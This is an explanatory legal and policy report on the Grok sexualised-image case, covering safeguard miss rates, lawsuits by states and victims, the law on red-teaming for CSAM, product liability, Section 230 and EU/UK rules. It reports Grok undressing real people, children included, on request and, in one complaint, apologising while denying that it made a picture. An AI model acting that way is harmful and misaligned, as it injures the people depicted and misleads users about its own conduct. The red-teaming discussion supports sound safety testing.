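Hash matching, which developers use to search training data, can also check the photographs that users upload. It rarely makes mistakes, so it barely affects lawful users, but it recognises only pictures that are already in a database and therefore can't detect one that Grok has just generated. The UK government says the scans its border officers run on phones have the same limit and do not detect new abuse images.

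Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom finalised rules on 16 November that require large platforms to go beyond matching and detect CSAM that nobody has fingerprinted before. The rules cover only content that users share publicly, so they would presumably apply to pictures in X's public threads but not to those that users keep private in Grok's app. They will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

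Limits on accounts, such as a cap on the number of edits or an alert when one account keeps sexualising the same face, can reveal a pattern that checks on single pictures have missed. Such an alert should find a user like the man who allegedly used Grok on his stepdaughter's photograph thousands of times. A cap does not stop a user who wants only one picture, and it inconveniences people who edit many photographs for legitimate reasons.

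X first used a paywall and later added blocks in places where the pictures are illegal. According to Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, location blocks are inadequate because somebody in a permissive country can make a picture of a person in a restrictive one, and it can reach that person's country within minutes. The article also criticizes relying on removing pictures and punishing users, because both happen after the model has made the image and leave the model able to make more. These measures still reduce the number of pictures and deter some users, but they work best as a backup to controls on what the model generates.

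X's monitoring of images after they were posted seems to have been slow. According to Oregon's justice department, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified were still public on X a week or more later (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

### What gets through at Grok's volume

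A classifier that catches 90% of illegal pictures sounds effective, but the remaining 10% adds up quickly on a service this large. If users request *N* pictures a day, a fraction *q* of the requests would produce an illegal picture without safeguards, and the safeguards miss a fraction *m* of those, the number of illegal pictures that get through each day is:

*N* × *q* × *m*

The @Grok account posted about 4.6 million pictures in 11 days, or 418,000 a day. Suppose that 0.5% of requests would produce an illegal picture of a child. That is the share of pictures in the Center's sample that were sexualised images of likely children. It overstates the illegal share, because some of those pictures were probably legal.

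| Safeguards | Illegal pictures a day |
|---|---|
| None | 2,090 |
| One check that misses 10% | 209 |
| Two checks that each miss 10%, with unrelated errors | 21 |
| Two checks, where the second misses half of what got past the first | 105 |

The last row is probably closer to reality than the one above it, because the errors of two checks are usually related. If software can't tell from the uploaded photograph that a girl is 16, it will probably make the same mistake with the finished picture.

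The numbers are lower under American federal law, which has a narrower definition. If only one in a hundred of these pictures met it, two checks with unrelated errors would let through about 76 a year. So a developer at this scale can't promise that its model will never produce an illegal picture. But that doesn't excuse having no safeguards, because even one mediocre check would have stopped nine tenths of the illegal pictures.

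If the check also blocks 1% of lawful requests, it will refuse about 4,160 of them a day while catching 1,880 illegal ones, so more than two thirds of its refusals will be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake only means that a user does not get a picture, but it would be unacceptable if the company banned or reported every user whose request the software flagged. Bans and reports therefore need stronger evidence or a human reviewer.

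### What the states allege, and how rivals compare

Silverman writes that Oregon's complaint lists several industry-standard protections that Grok allegedly lacked:

- adequate red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce prohibited content, before release;
- filters on requests and outputs;
- evaluations by independent outsiders;
- effective monitoring of the methods users developed to get past restrictions.

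Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place".

SpaceXSI replied that its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after".

This does not necessarily contradict Oregon's allegations. The company was describing its system in November, and much of the complaint concerns the previous winter. The company also said its protections refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people, which may not include a picture of someone in a bikini. If classifiers were already checking every picture in early January, either the company had not set them to block people in underwear and bikinis or they were failing very often. The company's internal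 records should show which, and the states can ask for them in the lawsuits.

Oregon also relies on the companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC. xAI and X together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, a rise of 88%. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but better detection would also raise the number, and X's share presumably includes ordinary uploads unrelated to Grok. The complaint's figures on the quality of xAI's reports are more damaging. Fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has filed since the start of 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

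Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that nobody could use them to make sexualised images. The best public evidence for this comes from Reuters. After the January restrictions, its journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. When the journalists gave the same or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. The test was small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The subjects were adults, so the test doesn't show how the rivals handle pictures of children.

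Virginia's claim is still somewhat overstated. WIRED reported in December 2025 that, in its limited tests, Gemini and ChatGPT had both turned photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. The rivals' safeguards were imperfect too, although neither company had an account that posted the results under the woman's own photograph.

The companies also reacted differently to failures. DiResta and Szóka recall that when Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which were embarrassing but legal, Google switched off the feature until it fixed the problem. xAI left Grok's image tools running and began charging for them.

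xAI itself had once been more careful. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which had complained about Grok's image tool before the surge, wrote in January that the earlier version was a separate app with some "friction for using real photos". The @Grok account then made such pictures on command in a public feed. xAI therefore had a more cautious design available and chose not to use it there.

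### Why testing can be a crime

Red-teaming is the obvious way to find out how much a safeguard misses. Testers can study and then delete most kinds of harmful content that a successful test produces, but a successful test for CSAM may produce an illegal image, and US federal law has no general exemption for research.

A tester is in one respect in a worse legal position than xAI was during the surge, because the tester deliberately requests a particular picture and then looks at it, which makes knowledge easy to prove. The federal defence for people with fewer than three images covers possession but not production. A company that tests its model may therefore take on a criminal risk that it could avoid by not testing.

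No prosecutor appears to have charged a company over good-faith testing, but the legal uncertainty still discourages it. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Mithani that his organisation would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legal. NCMEC is the only group with federal authority to handle CSAM, so Thorn's engineers have to wait for outside partners to tell them how Thorn's detection models perform. Riana Pfefferkorn says red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits.

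Developers can use substitute tests. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can generate a child and a nude adult, the two concepts it would have to combine to produce sexual images of children. This test produces nothing illegal, but many general-purpose models would fail it, and it does not measure how well the filters around the model work.

xAI could also have lawfully tested most of what went wrong on X. Its staff could have uploaded photographs of themselves, as the Reuters journalists did, and asked Grok to undress them. With the image model switched off, they could have sent written requests for sexualised images of children to the request filter to see which ones the filter blocked. They could also have checked whether the age classifier recognised teenagers in ordinary clothed photographs. None of these tests involves making CSAM. The law does impede measuring how explicit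 a model's pictures of children can become, but that does not explain why the account accepted plain requests to put strangers in bikinis.

Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer, since the company advertises it as unfiltered. The company's record supports that doubt, at least for sexual pictures of adults.

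### Proposals for an American safe harbour

Pfefferkorn and other Stanford scholars want Congress to amend the CSAM laws so that good-faith red-teaming carries no criminal or civil liability under federal or state law. DiResta and Szóka support this and would extend it to outside auditors. In January 2026, after the Grok surge, Pfefferkorn urged in the New York Times that Congress hold immediate hearings on the idea.

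Other options are quicker but offer less protection. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute responsible testers. It did something similar in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. According to Newser's summary of Pfefferkorn's argument, that came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. An executive order could also help, but a new administration could revoke it as easily as it could withdraw a Justice Department policy. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it does not protect anyone from federal charges.

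The main objection to legal protection for testers is that an offender caught with CSAM could claim to be one. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a developer's employees and contractors, which answers much of this objection because an employer can confirm who was working on what. This limit would also exclude independent researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that AI companies' terms of service often forbid outsiders from trying to get past safeguards, so these researchers may need the company's permission as well as legal protection.

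Pfefferkorn describes the political resistance to a safe harbour for testing as a feeling that Congress should punish big technology companies instead of helping them. That reaction is understandable after the Grok case, but a safe harbour would not excuse a company for the pictures its users receive. It could even make developers easier to hold responsible, because they would lose one of their better reasons for not having tested.

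### Britain's authorised testers

In the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office accepted that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to significant risk if they tried. The 1978 Act already had a defence for people who make an indecent image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but they have to prove that making it was necessary, which might be hard for a company running thousands of routine tests.

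The new scheme lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The memorandum describes how it would work:

- The defence covers tests of whether somebody has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and of whether people could use it that way.
- Prohibited material includes extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM.
- The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it.
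- The regulations can make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the minister can then authorise individual testers without a further vote. Testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The foundation welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2025), noting that testers who inadvertently created criminal imagery could otherwise commit an offence.

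The scheme does not seem to be operating yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government does not appear to have made the testing regulations or named any authorised testers. Until it does, British developers face much the same risk as before.

Even then, the scheme will permit testing but not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argues in Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* that testing should be mandatory. Govender has a good point, because the developers most likely to apply for authorisation are those that already want to know what their models can produce.

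## Is an image generator that makes illegal images a defective product?

A developer that skips testing, or ignores the results, may have to compensate people harmed by the images its model produces. Product-liability law lets an injured person sue the company that made a defective product. Product-safety law lets a regulator order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous product, even if nobody has sued.

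Neither usually requires proof that someone at xAI knew about a particular picture, which is the main obstacle to a criminal case. American product liability is mostly state law and varies in its details, but a person suing xAI would generally have to show that:

- Grok is a product;
- its design was defective, which in many states means that a reasonable alternative design existed;
- the defect caused the injury; and
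- the injury is of a kind that product-liability law compensates.

### The lawsuits against xAI

Three private lawsuits make this argument, but so far the parties to two of them have mostly fought about which court should hear the case.

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, and made sexualised images of her as an adult. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) reports that she also accuses the company of stopping her X account from earning money in retaliation for complaining. Her lawyers argue that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance.

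xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas the same day, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue there. The New York judge denied her first request for an emergency order against further images but told xAI to explain why she should not have one (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)). The judge later ordered the case's transfer to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the move while St. Clair asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). St. Clair calls the company's own suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026)). In August xAI asked the Texas court to keep that suit alive, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports.

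A South Carolina woman filed the second suit, a class action, in San Jose on 23 January. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how she posted a clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next morning that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. X first refused to remove it, and more than a hundred people saw it over three days. When she complained to Grok, its output included an apology but also a statement that it had not made the picture. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and the unauthorised use of her likeness.

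KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) reports that three more people have joined her. xAI asked the judge to move this case to Texas too, because the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about its new terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind users to later changes. xAI also asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. The judge refused both requests in late September (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), so the case continues in California.

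Three Tennessee teenagers started the third suit, a class action, in March, and Jane Doe 4 joined it in July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) lists the suit's claims as producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs want better safeguards as well as money. Two Arkansas families filed similar suits in late July over pictures of their daughters. No court appears to have decided yet whether Grok is defective.

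### Is software a product?

Courts developed product liability for physical goods such as cars and power tools. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible property but includes other things if they are distributed and used similarly enough. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

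The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those against the company's founders and Google. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

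Conway's decision carries modest legal weight, although the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, called it "truly historic". A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court considered the question.

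Conway's distinction is harder to apply to Grok, because the harm comes from what the picture shows. xAI could argue that the plaintiffs are objecting to content. But the plaintiffs say that software should not undress strangers on request and post the results, which sounds much more like a complaint about design than a request for a court to judge the idea behind a picture.

Other courts have been less willing to call software a product. In October 2023, a California judge handling hundreds of claims that social media had harmed young people dismissed the product-liability claims but let negligence claims proceed, as the later *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024) recounts. Losing the product argument would not end the cases against xAI, because a negligence claim does not require a product, only proof that the company failed to take reasonable care.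 The complaint in the January class action offers some evidence of such a failure. It says that in July 2025, less than two weeks before xAI released its image tool Grok Imagine, a senior employee wrote that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team.

### Comparing Grok with a safer Grok

In New York, the plaintiff has to show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its dangers outweighed its usefulness. California has two tests, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This risk-utility test suits complex products because consumers may not know how to judge their safety.

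The test compares the actual design with a safer alternative, weighing the extra cost of the safeguards against the harm they would prevent. Grok's usefulness for writing emails or drawing landscapes doesn't help xAI, because a version with better safeguards would do those things equally well.

To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose users make 400,000 image requests a day, and 40,000 of them would produce a sexualised picture of a real person who has not consented. Each of those pictures does $20 of harm on average. The other 360,000 requests are harmless, and refusing one causes the user $1 worth of inconvenience. The developer could check every finished picture or refuse to edit any photograph of a person.

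| Per day | Check every picture | Refuse all edits of people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures prevented | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Harm avoided | $640,000 | $800,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3,600 | 200,000 |
| Computing cost | $800 | $800 |
| Total cost | $4,400 | $200,800 |

The check is clearly worthwhile, so a design without it would fail the test. This result does not depend much on the $20 figure. The check pays for itself as long as the average harm exceeds:

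$4,400 ÷ 32,000 ≈ $0.14 per picture

The South Carolina plaintiff says one bikini picture led to five hours of unpaid work for her, worth at least $36 at the federal minimum wage.

Banning edits of people would prevent 8,000 more harmful pictures than the check does, avoiding another $160,000 of harm, but it would cost an extra $196,400. A developer that already ran the check would not need to add the ban unless the average harm per picture were above about $25. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but they are supposed to weigh the same harms and costs.

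xAI might add the revenue it would lose if users left for a more permissive service. A court might count customers who wanted lawful adult pictures. It is unlikely to count the pleasure of people who wanted to undress strangers as a benefit of the design. Just Security makes a similar point about technology with both good and bad uses: the good uses are a poor defence if the harm is severe and foreseeable and the developer could have prevented it with proportionate controls.

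The plaintiffs can point to several alternative designs. The January complaint proposes filters, a ban on posting such pictures publicly, and a way for Grok to delete its own posts when the person shown objects. Posting privately by default would have cost xAI almost nothing. The plaintiffs can also point to rivals' products, since Google's and OpenAI's chatbots both refused the prompt "put her in a bikini" when NPR tried it in July.

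Plaintiffs in American federal courts cannot use X's January fix to prove that the earlier design was defective. The courts do not allow later safety improvements as evidence of a defect because companies might then hesitate to make them. Plaintiffs can use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputes that.

The Tennessee suit's case against Stability AI includes an unusual example of an alternative design. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and many users complained. The plaintiffs allege that it then weakened the restrictions in later versions to win those users back. If so, the company had already built the safer design. But the users' complaints show that the filter had drawbacks, and a jury would have to decide how much these affected lawful uses. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion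 that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

The January class action also claims, as a fallback, that Grok had a manufacturing defect, meaning it differed from its intended design. This claim seems weak, because Grok responded to all users in much the same way.

### When someone else used the product

Most people in Grok's pictures had not asked for them, but that is not much of an obstacle to a product liability claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let people sue over a crash caused by a defect in somebody else's car. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, since they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one. A woman whose photograph a stranger edits with Grok has no such chance either.

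Bystanders may also have an advantage over users in the dispute about terms of service. One plaintiff in the January class action is not alleged to use X, so she seems unlikely to have agreed to sue in Texas. She learned in February that police had arrested her father, who she alleges had used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child.

The user's own wrongdoing is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. A defendant can escape liability if a third person's unforeseeable crime was an independent cause of the harm. New York's highest court went further in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), holding that gun manufacturers owed no duty to shooting victims who accused them of careless marketing. The court considered the manufacturers too remote from the shootings, which happened after several other people had handled the guns.

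xAI is much closer to the misuse. It receives each request, carries it out on its own servers and can refuse. Many American courts also hold that a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless in the first place. After months of such requests, xAI could easily foresee more of them.

In some cases, the user did not ask for the harmful content. The January complaint describes a reporter who tested Grok's "spicy" mode in August 2025 and received topless videos of Taylor Swift without requesting nudity. If a harmless request produces a nude picture of a real person, xAI can hardly blame the harm on a crime by the user.

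A plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the harm. xAI could argue that a determined offender would have used another app. That argument is weak in Jane Doe 4's case. According to Michigan Public, police told her that her stepfather had chosen Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. The argument is also weak for pictures in X's public threads, since no other image tool would have posted them under the woman's own photograph.

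Causation is hardest to prove for the three Tennessee teenagers. WPLN reports that the perpetrator did not use Grok or X. The original complaint alleged that he used a third-party app that had licensed xAI's model, according to Quartz. The amended complaint alleges that the app on his phone relied on Stability AI's tools. An app can use more than one model, so both allegations may be true, but the plaintiffs will need technical records to show which company's model made which picture. If xAI's model made the pictures, licensing it to another business would not necessarily protect xAI, because the supplier of a defective component can be liable for the injuries it causes.

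### Can a court compensate distress?

The January class action lists lost time, distress, harassment, damage to reputation and loss of privacy. These are real injuries, but product-liability law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, and many states are reluctant to award damages for distress alone. *Garcia* did not test this limit because a child had died.

The venue could therefore affect the result. A Texas statute requires a plaintiff in a design-defect case to prove that there was a safer alternative design and that the harm was death, personal injury or property damage. X's terms choose Texas law as well as Texas courts. A case that moves between federal courts normally keeps the law of the state where it started, but the Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that this does not apply when a case is moved to enforce a contract's choice of court. A plaintiff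 who loses the argument about the terms of service could end up under Texas law, which is less favourable.

Someone who develops post-traumatic stress disorder or depression and needs treatment has a stronger personal injury claim than someone who felt humiliated for a week, though courts differ about whether a purely mental illness is enough. Many of the women in the pictures probably could not prove a personal injury. Claims about reputation or likeness may fit their cases better, since those claims are meant for injuries to dignity. California's statute on the commercial use of a person's likeness, for example, allows a plaintiff to recover at least $750 without proving a larger loss. But she has to show that xAI used her likeness to advertise or sell something, and a picture that Grok made for one user is not obviously an advertisement.

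### Are the pictures protected speech?

The First Amendment limits civil lawsuits as well as criminal laws. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were speech and that Garcia's claims were therefore unconstitutional. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept this at that early stage, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. But she did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and the parties settled before the court resolved the question.

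Pictures are normally speech too, and a program that makes them is useful for satire, art and lawful pornography. xAI raised this argument in a different case, its challenge to a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology and allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. According to MPR News (2026), the company says the law would significantly restrict the free-speech rights of Grok's users. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any such rights belong to the users, not to xAI.

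Neither side has won the free-speech argument over Minnesota's AI nudification law. On 4 September a federal judge left the law in force without deciding that question (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). A federal appeals court later put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

The free-speech defence is weakest for CSAM and obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, and stronger for a bikini picture of an adult. Even for such pictures, some of the proposed design changes barely restrict expression. For example, if Grok could not automatically post an edited photograph beneath the original, users could still make the picture and publish it themselves.

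### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is often an internet company's first defence. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on X, the victim can sue the author but generally not X. Without this rule, a platform with millions of users might have to check every post or stop accepting posts.

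The protection covers only other people's content. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a picture can have more than one provider. xAI is arguably one, because its model generates the body in the picture. St. Clair argues in her complaint, as quoted by The Verge, that what Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation".

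Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* reports that many legal scholars think X may not be immune from liability for images made with its own AI tools. Ari Waldman said X would be immune if a third party had created the image, but that immunity does not automatically apply when people create it with the company's own AI tools. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a class on AI in litigation, predicted that a higher court would eventually deny protection to language models. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

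xAI's best counter-argument comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). In that case, a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal, but not if it merely offers neutral tools. xAI could say that Grok is a neutral tool and that the user's request supplied everything unlawful. This would be more convincing for a program that only resized photographs or corrected their colours. Grok adds the very part that makes the picture intimate.

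Section 230 immunity is also hard to combine with a free-speech defence. If xAI says the pictures are its own speech, it comes close to admitting that it created them, which would forfeit the immunity. That may be one reason xAI spoke in Minnesota of its users' rights.

Recent rulings on ordinary platforms are mixed. In *Doe v. X Corp.* (2025), two boys sued over sexual videos of them that strangers had posted on Twitter. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, but it allowed claims that Twitter had been too slow to report the videos to NCMEC and that the site's defective design made it hard for users to report CSAM. Waldman sees the decision as a sign that courts are narrowing the immunity. Google and TikTok cite it to argue the opposite, that Section 230 bars product claims that are really complaints about content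 moderation (MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025)). The boys asked for further review in February 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026)).

In March 2026 a Minnesota state judge refused to dismiss the state's lawsuit against TikTok, reasoning that the state objected to "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm" and not to particular videos (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). In July another judge considered a suit against Google over what its AI had generated about the activist Robby Starbuck, but avoided the most novel questions (Claims Journal, 2026).

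No court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers an image generator. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, suggests that the Tennessee case might settle this. Under the statute's wording, Section 230 should not protect xAI for the pictures Grok generates, but it should still protect X when a user downloads one and posts it again.

### Europe's new product-liability rules

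The EU settled whether software is a product in Directive 2024/2853, which expressly includes software and mentions AI systems in its preamble. It replaces a 1985 directive that covered "movables" and electricity. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so they do not cover the images Grok made the previous winter. They would cover a new version of Grok that xAI released after that date, and probably an older version that it substantially modified.

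A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Under the preamble, this includes misuse that "is not unreasonable under the circumstances". xAI could argue that committing a crime is always unreasonable. A victim would reply that the directive protects the public as well as the user, and that people are entitled to expect a mainstream chatbot not to generate images of them undressed.

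Several other rules would help victims:

- The manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless.
- If a defect and another person's act both contributed to the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
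- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative there.

The directive is much narrower in the kinds of harm it covers. It allows compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a victim with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could claim. But according to the preamble, an infringement of privacy does not by itself create liability. The student whose picture strangers edited would need evidence of a medical condition, and if she was only angry and embarrassed, she would have to use another law.

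The preamble also says that information, such as the content of media files, is not a product. xAI might cite this because a picture is a media file, but the claim concerns the software that made the picture, not the file.

### Britain's older statute

The UK left the EU before the new directive was adopted and still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old one. The Act makes producers liable without proof of carelessness, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". English judges have tended to treat software on a disk as goods, but not downloaded software. Grok runs on the company's servers, and people who use it on X don't receive a copy, so it is even further from the traditional idea of goods than a downloaded program.

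If a court did accept that Grok was a product, the victim might have less trouble proving injury, because the Act defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's mental condition. Distress alone would probably not be enough. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, and software is one of the main reasons. For now, a British victim would do better to rely on negligence or privacy law.

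### Could a safety regulator recall a model?

Compensation arrives years after the injury, if at all, so a regulator that could have ordered a fix in January 2026 would have been more useful to most victims. A recall of Grok would also be simpler than a recall of cars, because xAI runs the model itself and could withdraw or repair the image tool for every user at once. Stability AI could not do the same with Stable Diffusion, because people have copies on their own computers.

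In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order companies to repair, replace or refund products that create a substantial risk of injury. But the statute defines a consumer product as an "article", and Congress was thinking of physical things when it passed the law in 1972. The agency has dealt with software that makes a device dangerous, such as a faulty program in a heater. An online image generator does not make a device dangerous, and the injuries it causes are mostly not physical. An order to recall Grok would probably fail in court.

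British regulators face a similar obstacle. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 let them order dangerous consumer products to be withdrawn or recalled, but the rules are about health and safety and do not mention stand-alone software. Parliament updated these rules in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers can use that Act to regulate software inside a toy or a phone, but apparently not a model that people reach through a website.

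The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, offers the best chance of treating an image generator as a dangerous product. It covers "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not it is connected to other items. This wording is broad enough to include stand-alone software, although it does not say so explicitly. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product. They would have to show a risk to health, and the regulation's preamble recognises risks to mental health. They would probably find this easier for pictures of children or for organised harassment than for a single bikini picture.

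No product-safety authority appears to have used these powers against Grok. The European and British regulators that investigated it relied on laws about online platforms and personal data, which do not require them to prove that a chatbot is a product.

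## Can consumer-protection and privacy law be used against the developer?

Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico have all sued over Grok under consumer-protection law, as the city of Baltimore had done in March. Regulators in Canada, Britain and Ireland have used privacy law. Both kinds of law are useful to public authorities because they regulate how a business behaves. A state that proves X misled its users does not have to show that any picture was CSAM, that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to make it, or that a victim developed a medical condition. Under the Maryland definitions that Baltimore relies on, a practice can be illegal even if it misled nobody and caused no damage.

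### Deception and unfairness

A company deceives consumers if it makes a false or misleading statement about its product, or leaves out something important. Many states also ban unfair practices, and often follow the federal definition, under which a practice is unfair if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- they cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

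Some statutes, including Oregon's, forbid "unconscionable" tactics, which roughly means taking gross advantage of a customer.

In the Grok cases, the deception claims concern what the companies said about their safeguards, while the unfairness claims concern releasing an image tool that would foreseeably harm people. Deception is the safer claim in one respect. A company's statements about its own product are its own content, so Section 230 should not protect them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

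### What the companies said about Grok

Virginia's Consumer Protection Act lists deceptive practices but has no general ban on unfair ones, so the state has to base its case on false statements. It sued SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and others in a state court in Richmond. According to Rankin, the state alleges that the companies falsely claimed to have "implemented and enforced safeguards" against harmful sexual images, and that X's January statements about its new restrictions were false or misleading.

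X can argue that its announcement of 14 January concerned only the @Grok account, which did become much stricter. But even a literally true statement can mislead people into thinking the problem is over. The companies later told Canada's privacy regulator that they had applied the same measures to Grok's app and website that day, yet the Washington Post reported on 15 January that the app was still undressing people. In March, X also told the regulator that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", which would make it harder for X to rebut an accusation that it had exaggerated its fix.

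Baltimore's complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), draws on earlier statements. It quotes X's rules, which promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and allowed only consensual adult nudity. It also quotes written evidence to the US Senate from January 2024, in which Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, said the policy on child exploitation could extend to computer-generated images. The city also quotes xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people.

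The companies will probably say that these are rules for users, not descriptions of what the software can do, and that "zero tolerance" is too vague to be a factual claim. This defense is reasonable when a platform's users break its rules, but weaker when the platform's sister company runs the account that posts the forbidden pictures.

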